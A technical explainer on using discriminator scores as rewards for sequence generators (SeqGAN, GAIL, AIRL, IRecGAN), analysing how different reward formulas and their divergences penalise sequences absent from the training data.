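# Discriminator scores as rewards for sequence generators, and how they penalise sequences unlike the training data

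## Training a sequence generator against a discriminator

A sequence generator is a model that builds its output one step at a time. For example, a language model writes words, a recommender such as IRecGAN picks items for a user, and a robot controller issues motor commands. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model through trial and numerical feedback, uses the same terms for all of them. The model is a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible next step (the action) given the situation so far (the state). A complete run, such as a finished text or one episode of robot movement, is a trajectory. A reward is a number attached to a trajectory or a single step, and training adjusts the policy to raise its average reward.

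The rules of a board game determine the reward, but nobody has a formula for a natural conversation or a steady walk. There are many recordings of both, however, and these can be used as reference data, which may consist of logs, demonstrations or a stronger model's answers. A second model, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the reference data from the output of the sequence generator, called the policy. For any sequence, the discriminator returns a probability D that the sequence is real, meaning that it came from the reference data. This realism score can then serve as the policy's reward.

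The method dates from the mid-2010s and is still in use. *TAD* (2026) trains robot policies that turn images and instructions into movement, using a discriminator reward computed from a teacher model's trajectories. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) combines a discriminator reward with a term that trains the policy to copy the teacher's actions directly.

### The adversarial objective

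The idea comes from image generation. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. The generator G turns random noise z into a sample G(z), and the discriminator D estimates the probability that a sample x came from the data. Both networks train on one quantity, which D pushes up and G pushes down:

min over G, max over D:  E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

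E is the average over real samples in the first term and over generated samples in the second. The first term is high when D gives real samples a probability near 1, and the second when it gives generated samples a probability near 0. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

Training alternates between k updates of D and one of G, with k = 1 in the original experiments. Fitting D completely in every round would take too much computation, and on a finite dataset D would overfit. If training succeeds, the generator's distribution matches the data distribution, and D's best output is 1/2 everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this match is the only optimum of the game. Their proof that training reaches it assumes that the models have unlimited capacity and that the discriminator reaches its ideal value (a ratio of probabilities)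 at each step. Real networks meet neither condition, and Goodfellow and colleagues justify using them by how well they perform in practice.

The same paper also changed the generator's half of the objective. Early in training the generated samples are poor and D is close to 0 for all of them, where log(1 − D) is nearly flat, so the generator gets very little to learn from. The paper therefore had G maximise log D instead, which has the same end point but a much steeper slope when D is near 0. The formula applied to D was thus a separate design choice from the beginning.

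### From gradient to reward

An image generator learns from D by backpropagation. The training program computes how D's score would change if each pixel were slightly brighter or darker, then traces those changes back to the generator's weights. This does not work for text because, as Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) explain in *SeqGAN*, a slight change to a word usually corresponds to no word in the dictionary. The policy samples one entry from a list, and that choice has no useful derivative. The same is true of a recommender choosing from a catalogue. A robot's actions may be continuous, but the next state comes from a world or simulator whose equations the learner does not have, so the learner cannot trace derivatives through that step.

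The discriminator's score does not have to be used as a reward. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an overview of generative adversarial networks, lists three ways to handle discrete outputs, and only one of them, REINFORCE, uses the score as a reward. Another replaces the hard choice of a word with a smooth approximation, and the third has the generator produce continuous values that a later step decodes into words.

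Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced REINFORCE as a family of updates that follow the gradient of expected reward. With the realism score as the reward, the update direction is

∇J(θ) = E[ D(Y) · ∇ log G(Y) ]

where θ stands for the policy's weights, J for its expected reward, Y for a sequence that the policy has sampled and G(Y) for the probability it gave that sequence. The derivation takes one line. The gradient of the expected score is the sum over all sequences of D(Y) · ∇G(Y), and since ∇G = G · ∇ log G, that sum is an average over the policy's own samples. D enters only as a number, so nobody needs its derivative. In practice the program samples a batch of sequences, scores each one, and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its score. Probabilities must still sum to one, so sequences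 with above-average scores tend to gain at the expense of the rest. A sequence that the policy never samples earns nothing, however realistic it would have been.

### SeqGAN and the scoring of unfinished sequences

The log-probability of a sequence is a sum of one term per word, so the plain update multiplies every word's term by the same score. *ReGAN* (Balagopalan, Ravaut and colleagues, 2018) uses this update unchanged. It is simple and correct on average, but it does not separate the good words in a sequence from the bad ones. *Are You Talking to Me?* (2017), on dialogue about images, gives the example of a machine answer, "I can't tell", that receives a low score. "I" was a reasonable start and deserved a high reward, but it receives the same penalty as the two words after it. In reinforcement learning, this is called the credit assignment problem.

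SeqGAN's answer is to give each word its own score. The obstacle is that the discriminator learns from finished sequences and has no meaningful score for half of one. So the program finishes the half sequence itself, several times over. Suppose the policy has written the first t words of a T-word sequence. A roll-out policy, in the experiments simply a copy of the generator, completes the sequence N times by random sampling, the discriminator scores all N completed versions, and the average becomes the value of having chosen the t-th word:

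Q(y₁ … yₜ) = (1/N) · [ D(Y¹) + D(Y²) + … + D(Yᴺ) ]

If four completions score 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the word's value Q is their average, 0.4. After the last word there is nothing left to complete, so Q is D's score for the finished sequence. Because Q averages over completions, it depends on what the current policy tends to write next, and a promising word gets a low value if the policy usually follows it with nonsense.

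Yu and colleagues first use ordinary supervised training to teach the generator to predict each next word of the reference data. They then generate sequences from it as negatives, the examples of "not real", and train the discriminator on these and the real ones. After that, they alternate between training the two. They sample sequences from the generator, compute Q for every word and make a REINFORCE update with Q in place of the single score. Then they generate new negatives, as many as there are real examples, and train the discriminator again.

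Yu and colleagues tested SeqGAN on an artificial language defined by a randomly initialised network. They drew 10,000 sequences of length 20 from the network as training data, then measured how improbable each model's output was under that network, so lower scores are better. Random output scored 10.31, supervised training alone 9.04, a version rewarded by BLEU (a standard measure of word overlap with reference texts) 8.95, and SeqGAN 8.74. In a second test, 70 experts on Chinese poetry judged whether each of 60 poems was written by a human. They judged 54% of SeqGAN's poems to be human-written, compared with 42% of those from supervised training and 60% of the genuine ones.

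The gains are real but more limited than they appear. The artificial measure scores only how probable each output is under the true language, so a generator that kept repeating one very probable sequence would score well. Twenty poems per source is also a small sample. Training was sensitive to how often each model was updated. When the generator took many updates for each discriminator update, it improved quickly at first, but then the discriminator fell behind and its signal became misleading.

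Roll-outs also take a lot of computation. With ten completions per word, a single 20-word sequence needs 191 discriminator scores. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017) tried training the discriminator on partial sequences as well as whole ones, which was much faster but less accurate. Goyal, Ke and colleagues (2017), in *ACTUAL*, object that the noise in roll-out estimates grows with the length of the sequence. They replace roll-outs with a critic, a third network that learns to predict the final score from an unfinished sequence. This reduces the noise but adds some systematic error.

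All of these variants depend on the supervised phase before adversarial training. Balagopalan and colleagues' generator learned nothing without it, even on a toy grammar of five symbols. Goyal and colleagues report the same for their critic, and *Are You Talking to Me?* kept feeding human answers to the generator throughout adversarial training. A realism score seems to be a useful signal only when the policy is already near the data.

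### GAIL and the occupancy measure

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied the same adversarial training to control tasks. Its method, GAIL, uses an expert's demonstrations as the reference data. The discriminator scores one state-action pair at a time, such as a posture and a push of the leg. Each step therefore gets its own reward, and GAIL does not need to complete unfinished trajectories to score them.

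The target changes as well. GAIL tries to match the expert's occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each pair, with later visits counting for less:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, P(sₜ = s) is the probability of being in state s at time t, γ is a discount factor below 1, and the sum runs over all time steps. Ho and Ermon rely on a known theorem that each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. So if the expert's policy depends only on the current state, a learner that visits every state-action pair as often as the expert does is following that policy.

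In each round of GAIL, the current policy acts in the environment to produce trajectories. The discriminator then takes a training step on state-action pairs from those trajectories and from the demonstrations. Finally, the policy takes a reinforcement learning step, using a method that limits how far it can move in one update. Ho and Ermon label the classes in reverse, with D high for the learner's pairs, and give the policy a cost of log D. If D is instead the probability that a pair is real, the equivalent reward is −log(1 − D). SeqGAN uses D itself as the reward. The choice of reward formula remains open, and *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a language model to search for better ones.

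With an ideal discriminator, GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they are equal. The objective is to match behaviour, and *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that the rewards GAIL learns may not correspond to any true reward for the task.

### Why not simply copy the actions?

Behavioural cloning is a much simpler way to use demonstrations. It uses supervised learning to train the learner to predict the expert's action from the expert's state, without a discriminator or practice in the environment. But because the learner trains only on states the expert visited, one mistake can take it to a state where it has no example to follow and is likely to make another.

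*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound, which is that a learner that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can incur up to T²ε extra loss over T steps. The bound is quadratic because the learner has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T later steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, the bound is 10 units of loss, compared with 0.1 if mistakes were isolated. The same problem arises when a text generator trained only on human text continues from its own output.

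In GAIL, the learner acts in the environment during training, so its detours from the demonstrations appear among its state-action pairs. The discriminator gives those pairs low scores because the demonstrations lack them. The update credits each action with the rewards that follow it, so the policy learns to avoid detours or recover from them. Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behavioural cloning on nine simulated control tasks. On most of the harder tasks, GAIL reached at least 70% of expert performance with nearly every amount of data they tried. On the hardest, a three-dimensional humanoid, it equalled the expert with every amount, while behavioural cloning never passed 60%. Behavioural cloning did better on Reacher, an arm-control task, where it needed fewer demonstrations. GAIL also needed about as much interaction with the environment as was used to train the experts from the true reward.

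*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later showed that this quadratic growth is not inevitable. When a learner clones a deterministic expert using the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models, its shortfall in reward relative to the expert grows only linearly with the number of steps, and need not grow at all if total reward is held to a fixed range. The result assumes that the learner's class of policies contains the expert's and that the learner uses the same weights at every step.

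For continuous actions, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a smooth, deterministic imitator can suffer errors that grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that damps small disturbances by itself. Their proof also covers methods in GAIL's family that get no further contact with the environment. This suggests that GAIL's advantage in control owes a good deal to interacting with the environment, and that a discriminator without that interaction would not have been enough. For text, where Foster and colleagues' result applies better, compounding error is a weaker argument for adversarial training than it seemed in 2016.

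### Sequences missing from the data

Ho and Ermon noticed a problem with their target of matching the recorded state-action frequencies exactly. Demonstrations are finite, so in any large environment most state-action pairs never occur in them, and a learner that met the target could never visit those pairs, "simply due to lack of data". They therefore replaced exact matching with a smoother penalty, but this change does not determine how large the penalty is or where it applies.

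Whether a sequence counts as missing from the training data also depends on the discriminator's input. A trajectory can be new as a whole even if each of its state-action pairs is common in the demonstrations. GAIL's discriminator scores one pair at a time, so it has no basis for scoring such a trajectory low, while one that takes whole sequences as input, like SeqGAN's, might score it low. A sequence may be missing because it is gibberish, or it may be a good one that nobody happened to record.

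## What the ideal score says about an unfamiliar sequence

We can work out exactly how a realism score treats a sequence missing from the data if the discriminator is ideal, meaning it has learned all it can from its examples. Real discriminators fall short of this ideal, but they are trained to approach it, and most of the reward formulas in use are derived from it.

### The ideal discriminator

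Take a single sequence. Let p be its probability under the reference data and g its probability under the policy. Its contribution to the adversarial objective is

p · log D + g · log(1 − D)

An ideal discriminator can have a separate value of D for every sequence, so the best D for this one depends only on p and g. The slope of the expression is p/D − g/(1 − D). Setting it to zero gives the formula that Goodfellow and colleagues proved:

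D* = p / (p + g)

Dividing the ideal score D* by 1 − D* gives the density ratio p/g. A sequence that is equally common in the data and in the policy's output has a ratio of 1 and a score of 1/2, while a ratio of 4 gives a score of 0.8. The score and the ratio can each be computed from the other, so choosing a reward formula means choosing how to turn the ratio into a reward.

The formula holds when the discriminator trains on equal numbers of real and generated sequences. With ten generated sequences for each real one, g would be multiplied by ten and nearly every score would drop.

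The objective does not determine an ideal score for a sequence that neither the data nor the policy ever produces, because both of its terms are zero there and any value of D is equally good. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the discriminator does not need to be defined for such sequences. A trained network still outputs a score for them, but that score depends on how the network generalises, and the objective does not correct it.

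The ideal score also depends on what p means. If p describes the process behind the recordings, such as people writing messages, then a good sentence that nobody recorded has a small but positive p. If p is a sequence's share of the recorded file, every sequence outside the file has p = 0. The theory is about the process, but the discriminator is trained only on the file. If it fitted the file perfectly, it would score every new sequence at 0, good or bad.

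### A score for over-production

Suppose a chat model's possible replies to a message include these four. A stock greeting has probability 0.4 in the reference data and 0.1 under the policy. An odd joke has probability 0.001 in the data and 0.0001 under the policy. An evasive reply also has probability 0.001 in the data, but 0.1 under the policy. A garbled reply never occurs in the data and has probability 0.05 under the policy. The table gives each reply's ideal score and its reward under four common formulas, using natural logarithms.

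| Reply | p | g | p/g | D | log D | −log(1−D) | log D − log(1−D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.80 | −0.22 | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| Joke | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.91 | −0.10 | 2.40 | 2.30 |
| Evasion | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.62 | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| Garbled | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | −∞ | 0 | −∞ |
| Limit as p → 0, g fixed | | | 0 | 0 | −∞ | 0 | −∞ |

The joke is 400 times rarer in the data than the greeting, yet it has the highest score because the policy produces it only a tenth as often as it appears in the data. The evasion scores 0.01 because the policy produces it a hundred times as often as it appears in the data. If the policy told the joke once in every thousand replies, the joke's ideal score would fall to 0.5, and at one reply in ten it would score the same as the evasion. So the ideal score measures over-production by the policy, and rarity in the data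 does not lower it as long as the sequence is at least as rare in the policy's output.

A high-scoring sequence can also have little influence on training. The policy samples the joke once in 10,000 replies, so the joke rarely earns a reward. The policy samples the greeting a thousand times as often, so the greeting dominates the update despite its lower score.

The formula also doesn't measure how far a reply is from the real ones. A reply that differs from a real one by a single misplaced letter and a reply of random characters can both have p = 0, in which case both score 0. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) prove a general version of this in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*. If the data and the generator have no outputs in common, a perfect discriminator exists, and the usual measures of difference between the two distributions are at their maximum, however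 close the outputs are. In one experiment, they trained an image generator for 25 epochs, froze it, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's error quickly went to zero even though the images were already very good.

Lui, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Manifold Learning on Generative Adversarial Networks*, see some merit in this strictness. They show that if the Jensen-Shannon divergence is below its maximum, the generator must produce at least some outputs that lie exactly within the data's support. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, gives no such guarantee, because it can be tiny even when the two distributions' supports don't overlap.

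### No reward, or an unlimited loss

The bottom row of the table shows that the four formulas penalise unfamiliar sequences in two ways. As a sequence becomes rarer in the data, D and −log(1−D) approach zero, so the sequence earns almost no reward. The other two, log D and the log ratio log D − log(1−D), fall without limit, by about 0.69 each time p halves, so the reward can become arbitrarily negative.

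A reward of zero still discourages a sequence, since the policy update favours rewards above the average. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) shows that with an ideal discriminator the policy's average D cannot exceed 1/2, and its average −log(1−D) cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69. The garbled reply can therefore fall below the average by at most 0.5 when the reward is D, and by at most 0.69 when it is −log(1−D). Under log D or the log ratio, one garbled reply could outweigh everything else in the batch, although in practice the penalty is large rather than infinite because a trained discriminator never outputs exactly zero.

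The formulas group differently when the policy produces a sequence too rarely. D cannot rise above 1 or log D above 0, while −log(1−D) and the log ratio have no upper limit. Suppose the policy produces one sequence a tenth as often as it should and another a thousandth as often. Their rewards are nearly the same under log D, at −0.095 and −0.001, but are 2.4 and 6.9 under −log(1−D). Lui and colleagues argue from the corresponding gradients that log D is worse at recovering kinds of output that the policy has dropped, although they call their analysis inconclusive.

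The rewards also differ in sign. D and −log(1−D) are never negative, while log D is never positive, and this matters a great deal when the policy can control how long an episode lasts.

### The divergence behind each formula

Each formula corresponds to a divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution is from the data's. The basic one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and its direction matters:

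KL(g‖p) = average of log(g/p) over the policy's output
KL(p‖g) = average of log(p/g) over the data

Arjovsky and Bottou explain that KL(g‖p) penalises a generator extremely heavily for producing things the data lacks and very little for omitting things the data has. KL(p‖g) does the reverse. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is a compromise between them. It averages KL(p‖m) and KL(g‖m), where m = (p + g)/2 is the even mixture of the two distributions.

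To find the divergence for a formula, Damani and colleagues put the ideal D into the policy's average reward. The log ratio is the easiest case. Its average over the policy's output is the average of log(p/g), which is −KL(g‖p), so raising the reward lowers that divergence. For −log(1−D) the average is log 2 − KL(g‖m), which contains one of the two halves of Jensen-Shannon. For plain D, a little algebra gives

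Σ g · p/(p + g) = 1/2 − 1/4 · Σ (p − g)²/(p + g)

where the last sum is the Vincze-Le Cam divergence. Their appendix covers a fourth reward, the square root of D/(1−D), which corresponds to the squared Hellinger distance. The formula log D also gives a divergence of the same general family, the f-divergences, which average a convex function of the density ratio. This one has no standard name.

Damani and colleagues chose plain D for their own system, which multiplies the realism score by the result of a correctness check. They wanted a reward that is never negative, because a negative score would penalise the policy for being correct. They also wanted it bounded above and below, because very large rewards make the updates noisy. Of the four formulas they compare, only D meets both conditions.

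### What a training step does with a fixed score

These derivations leave out a detail of how training works. The ideal score depends on the policy: if the policy produces a sequence more often, g rises and D* falls. REINFORCE ignores this. It computes the scores, treats them as constants and adjusts the policy, and only afterwards does the discriminator catch up. Berger and Sebag (2018), in *New Losses for Generative Adversarial Learning*, work out the missing piece, which is the change in the ideal score as the policy changes:

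∇D* = −D*(1 − D*) · ∇ log g

When the reward is D, the exact gradient of the average reward is the sum of the usual REINFORCE term, in which D multiplies ∇ log g, and the average of ∇D*. Together, these terms multiply ∇ log g by D − D(1−D), which is D². A step that followed the Vincze-Le Cam divergence exactly would therefore use the square of the score as its reward. The greeting's reward would be 0.64 instead of 0.80, and the evasion's would be 0.0001 instead of 0.01.

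Training with plain D as the reward reduces a different divergence, KL(p‖m), which is the half of Jensen-Shannon that averages over the data. The derivative of KL(p‖m) with respect to g is −p/(p + g), which is −D, so each training step moves the policy in a direction that lowers KL(p‖m).

For the log ratio, the extra part is the same constant for every sequence, and adding a constant to all rewards does not change the average update. The step therefore follows KL(g‖p) exactly. For −log(1−D), Berger and Sebag show that the fixed-score step follows the whole Jensen-Shannon divergence, although the average reward contains only half of it.

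Arjovsky and Bottou proved that the fixed-score step for log D follows KL(g‖p) minus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The logarithms in that expression combine to give 2·KL(m‖p), which is also what the gradient given by Lui and colleagues amounts to. This quantity is never negative and reaches zero only when policy and data match, so the minus sign is harmless, although Arjovsky and Bottou thought it looked like a fault because it pushes the two distributions apart.

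| Reward | Divergence in the average reward | Divergence that a fixed-score step reduces | Its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Vincze-Le Cam | KL(p‖m) | log 2 |
| log D | unnamed f-divergence | 2·KL(m‖p) | none |
| −log(1−D) | KL(g‖m) | KL(p‖m) + KL(g‖m), twice Jensen-Shannon | 2 log 2 |
| log D − log(1−D) | KL(g‖p) | KL(g‖p) | none |

Each divergence in the third column is zero only when the policy equals the data, so with an ideal discriminator, refitted after every small step, all four formulas would lead to the same policy. They differ in the steps they take to get there and in which errors they accept when the policy cannot match the data exactly. The two formulas whose divergences have no maximum also give unlimited losses for unfamiliar sequences. Berger and Sebag warn that these identities hold for exact averages, but training uses small batches, which give estimates with very high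 variance when the policy is far from the data. They doubt that ordinary adversarial training minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence in that situation.

Penalising large rewards while learning them also keeps them within limits. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses imitation learning with a penalty on the squared reward, averaged over expert and learner steps. An earlier method, LS-IQ, used the same kind of penalty. If expert and learner steps have equal weight, the reward that maximises this objective is proportional to 2D − 1, which is the plain score rescaled so that an unfamiliar step now receives a fixed negative reward. Zhou and colleagues prove that for their algorithm, which also penalises departures from a reference policy, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K + 1/N, where K is the number of practice episodes and N the number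 of demonstrations. This error includes both penalties, so the result is not a faster rate for imitation itself.

### A search for better formulas

People worked out all of these formulas by hand, some from a chosen divergence and others, such as log D, for practical reasons. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, instead ran an automated search for formulas that work well in training, whether or not they have a theoretical justification. The search started from four existing formulas: −log(1−D), log D, the log ratio, and FAIRL, which is −(p/g)·log(p/g). In each of ten rounds, a language model (GPT-4.1-mini) received pairs of formulas with their results and wrote new ones that combined them. For every candidate, the program trained policies to convergence on a miniature version of Space Invaders and measured the Wasserstein distance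 between their behaviour and the expert's. The search covered 200 candidates in three hours.

The winner, with x standing for the log ratio, was

r(x) = 0.5 · sigmoid(x) · [tanh(x) + 1]

Since sigmoid(x) is D, and 0.5·[tanh(x) + 1] equals sigmoid(2x), the formula multiplies D by a steeper sigmoid of the same x. The resulting reward is 0.90 for the joke, 0.75 for the greeting, about one millionth for the evasion and zero for the garbled reply. The search therefore found a reward between 0 and 1 that is close to D for good sequences and drops to almost nothing much sooner than D does for bad ones.

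On the game used for the search, the new formula cut the distance to the expert by 20% and raised the normalised game score by 12.5% compared with −log(1−D), the best of the four starting formulas. It also did better than all four on two other miniature games. On five simulated robot tasks it had the best mean, but the log ratio had a slightly higher median and did better on the arm-control task Reacher. The new formula's advantage over −log(1−D) held with a second reinforcement learning algorithm, but in only three of five settings for regularising the discriminator.

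Chirra and colleagues explain the gain by the log ratios that occur in training. Most lie between −1 and 0, with a tail down to about −2, where the policy is behaving almost at random. At −2, −log(1−D) still gives 18% of the reward for a perfect match, while the new formula gives less than 1%. In an ablation that supports this explanation, the full formula did best, the steeper factor alone came second, and sigmoid(x) alone, which is the reward D, came last. These results suggest that a good formula has to be steep over the range of ratios the policy actually produces, as well as bounded. They do not contradict the choice of D by Damani and colleagues, who score whole answers from a language model and need the reward to work alongside a correctness check.

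FAIRL did badly on both the games and the robot tasks. Chirra and colleagues blame its reward, which falls steeply and without limit when p/g is large. Another possible reason comes from the fixed score. FAIRL is meant to reduce KL(p‖g), and the exact gradient for that divergence in Berger and Sebag uses p/g itself as the reward, so the reward always rises with the ratio. FAIRL's reward instead peaks at a ratio of about 0.37, so it is highest for steps that the policy takes about 2.7 times as often as they occur in the data.

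The paper seems to overstate one limitation when it says that the discovered formula matches no valid f-divergence and so has no theoretical guarantee. Its appendix turns any convex function f into the reward −f′(g/p). The same rule can be reversed to find a convex f for any reward that rises steadily with p/g, as the discovered formula does. The more serious limits are practical, because the search used a single small game and the tests covered only seven further tasks.

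### Long sequences

Each step in a sequence has a ratio, which is its probability under the data divided by its probability under the policy, given the steps before it. The ratio for the whole sequence is the product of these, so small differences compound. If every step has a ratio of 0.9, a sequence of 10 steps has a ratio of 0.35 and an ideal score of 0.26. At 50 steps, the ratio and the score are both about 0.005. Yet no single step is unusual, since each would score 0.47 by itself, close to the 0.5 of a perfect match.

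Ratios above 1 multiply as well, but a policy's own output mostly produces ratios below 1. The average log ratio over that output is −KL(g‖p), which is never positive. Until the policy matches the data, a typical long sequence it generates will have a ratio well below 1.

The four reward formulas differ in how well they separate the 50-step sequence, whose ratio is 0.9 at every step, from a worse one whose ratio is 0.8 at every step, or about 0.00001 overall. The rewards D and −log(1−D) are practically zero for both, so the policy learns little from the difference between them. The log ratio is −5.3 for the first sequence and −11.2 for the second. It is also the only one of the four for which the rewards for the separate steps sum to the reward for the whole sequence. With D, the total depends on whether each step is scored or only the whole sequence. Scored step by step, the sequence with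 ratios of 0.9 earns 23.7 of the 25 points that a perfect match would earn, a loss of 5%. Scored once as a whole, it earns 99% less than a perfect match would.

GAIL and related methods in robot control score single steps using a ratio of occupancy measures, which combine the probability of being in a state with the probability of the action taken there. Multiplying these ratios does not give the ratio for the whole trajectory. A step can score low because the expert seldom visits that state, even if the learner does exactly what the expert would do there.

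*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which introduced the log-ratio reward in this setting under the name AIRL, reports that scoring full trajectories gave high-variance estimates and "very poor learning". Its single-step version builds the ideal formula into the discriminator:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / [ exp f(s, a) + π(a|s) ]

Here the policy's own action probability π(a|s) replaces g. The program already has that number, so the network only has to learn f, the part that represents the data. At the optimum, f is the logarithm of the expert's action probability. According to the paper, a drawback of this reward is that it scores each action by what is best in the training environment. In several of the paper's experiments, the reward only encouraged copying the expert and failed when the environment changed.

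For language models, Damani and colleagues prefer to score the whole answer. They argue that a common alternative, a KL penalty that keeps the policy near an earlier version of itself one word or word fragment at a time, can stay low for an answer that reuses ordinary phrases but is plainly wrong as a whole. The word-level terms add up to a KL divergence for the whole answer, so the two methods differ mainly in how strongly they penalise such answers. Suppose one kind of bad answer makes up 10% of the reference output and the policy comes to produce nothing else. The KL penalty is then log 10, or about 2.3, which is small when spread over hundreds of words, while the ideal realism score for those answers falls to 0.09.

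When roll-outs spread a whole-sequence score over the steps, as in SeqGAN, an odd opening also shrinks the difference in reward between good and poor continuations. Suppose the opening alone has a ratio of 0.01. A good continuation with a ratio of 4 brings the whole sequence to 0.04, and a poor one with a ratio of 0.25 brings it to 0.0025. The scores are then about 0.04 and 0.002, so the reward barely favours the better continuation. After a normal opening with a ratio of 1, the same continuations would score 0.80 and 0.20. If the reward were the log ratio, the gap would be 2.8 after either opening, because the opening only adds a constant.

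*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Training for Online Recommendation* (Bai, Guan and Wang, 2019) uses this kind of scoring in the recommender IRecGAN. The discriminator takes a whole session as input, including the recommended items, the clicks and any purchases, and the paper applies the ideal formula to complete logged sessions. It scores unfinished sessions by averaging over roll-outs. The ratio of the opening stays in that average, because the discriminator takes the complete session as input. The paper's analysis, however, writes the average using only the probabilities of what comes after the opening, which would remove the problem of odd openings. The effect is probably mild in the paper's shopping data, because the average session has only 2.8 steps, and three steps with a ratio of 0.9 at each step still give a score of 0.42.

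## Using the score as a reward or as a weight

A policy rewarded only for realism can at best reproduce its reference data. A shop that trains a recommender on its own logs hopes to beat the older recommender recorded in them. Each sequence then has both a task reward, such as a purchase, and a realism score, which the training program has to combine.

### Adding and multiplying

Let q be the realism score and r the task reward. If the two are added, a drop of 0.1 in q lowers the total reward by 0.1 whether the sequence does its task well or badly, so a large enough task reward can offset any loss of realism. If they are multiplied, q acts as a weight on the task reward. The same drop then lowers the total by 0.1 times r, and a sequence with q near zero gets almost no reward however well it does the task. The product is also zero for every sequence that fails the task, so it doesn't reward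 the policy for producing realistic failures over unrealistic ones.

In *Continuous Trajectory Generation Based on Two-Stage GAN* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the generator produces routes through a city's road network. The reward for each step is the discriminator's score plus a term for how much closer the step brought the route to the nearest real route with the same start and destination. The second term measures distance from real routes, which the ideal realism score does not. Because the reward adds the two terms instead of multiplying them, the distance term still guides the generator when the discriminator scores every route near zero.

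### IRecGAN's reward

IRecGAN trains three networks on logged sessions: a user model, an agent and a discriminator. The user model uses the session so far to predict which item on the next list of recommendations the user will click and whether a purchase will follow. The agent is the policy that chooses the lists. Together they produce simulated sessions, with the user model in place of real customers. The discriminator's score trains both the user model and the agent.

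For each step of a simulated session, Bai and colleagues give the agent the reward

q(1 + 3r)

where r is 1 if the simulated user buys and 0 otherwise, and q for an unfinished session comes from roll-outs. Multiplied out, the formula is q + 3qr, so IRecGAN both adds and multiplies. The first term closes the gap in the plain product, because a realistic session without a purchase still earns something.

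The agent also trains on ten logged sessions for every simulated one, and q is set to 1 for the logged sessions. Even if simulated sessions matched logged ones perfectly, their ideal score would be only 0.5, so a simulated purchase would earn a reward of 2 where a logged purchase earns 4.

The table gives the reward for a familiar list with q = 0.5 and an unfamiliar one with q = 0.05. The last column shows the reward a simple sum would give. IRecGAN's rewards are never negative, but the last two rows include a harmful outcome, such as a complaint, with r = −1.

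| List and outcome | q | r | q(1 + 3r) | q + 3r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, no purchase | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Familiar, purchase | 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Unfamiliar, no purchase | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Unfamiliar, purchase | 0.05 | 1 | 0.2 | 3.05 |
| Familiar, harm | 0.5 | −1 | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| Unfamiliar, harm | 0.05 | −1 | −0.1 | −2.95 |

### What novelty costs

Under IRecGAN's formula, an unfamiliar list that sells gets less than half the reward of a familiar list that sells nothing. The rewards are equal when the unfamiliar list has a score of q = 0.125, since four times 0.125 is 0.5. By the ideal formula, that score means the policy shows the list seven times as often as it appears in the logs.

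That calculation generously assumes that a sale is certain. In the shopping data that Bai and colleagues used, only about 2.3% of clicks led to a purchase. At that rate, the realism term makes up most of the reward, and an average familiar list earns 0.53. A new list that raised the purchase rate to 10% would earn 1.3q, so it would need a score of at least 0.41 to match that, and the policy could show it only about 1.4 times as often as it appears in the logs.

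The weight still allows some improvement. If each list is a complete sequence, the agent trains only on simulated lists, and an ideal discriminator keeps up with every change in the policy, training settles where all the lists still in use earn the same reward. A list that earned more would become more common, and its score would fall. At the 2.3% purchase rate, the policy would end up showing a list about 6.5 times as often as the logs did if the list always sells, and about 0.87 times as often if it never sells. A list that the logging process never produces has a score of zero, so the policy would not use it.

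With the sum q + 3r, the policy would instead use only lists that are sure to sell, since even a perfect realism score of 1 could not make up for a missing sale worth 3. These lists would earn about 3.02. An invented list that the user model wrongly predicted would sell would earn 3.00, so realism would give almost no protection against the user model's mistakes. A smaller multiplier would protect better, but someone would have to tune it for each task.

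### Weighting a loss

When the task reward is negative, multiplying it by q turns the intended penalty for unfamiliarity into a bonus. In the table, a familiar list that does harm earns −1.0 and an unfamiliar one that does the same harm earns −0.1, so an agent that expected harm either way would choose the unfamiliar list. This happens because multiplying a reward by q is the same as subtracting (1 − q) times that reward, and subtracting a negative amount increases the reward.

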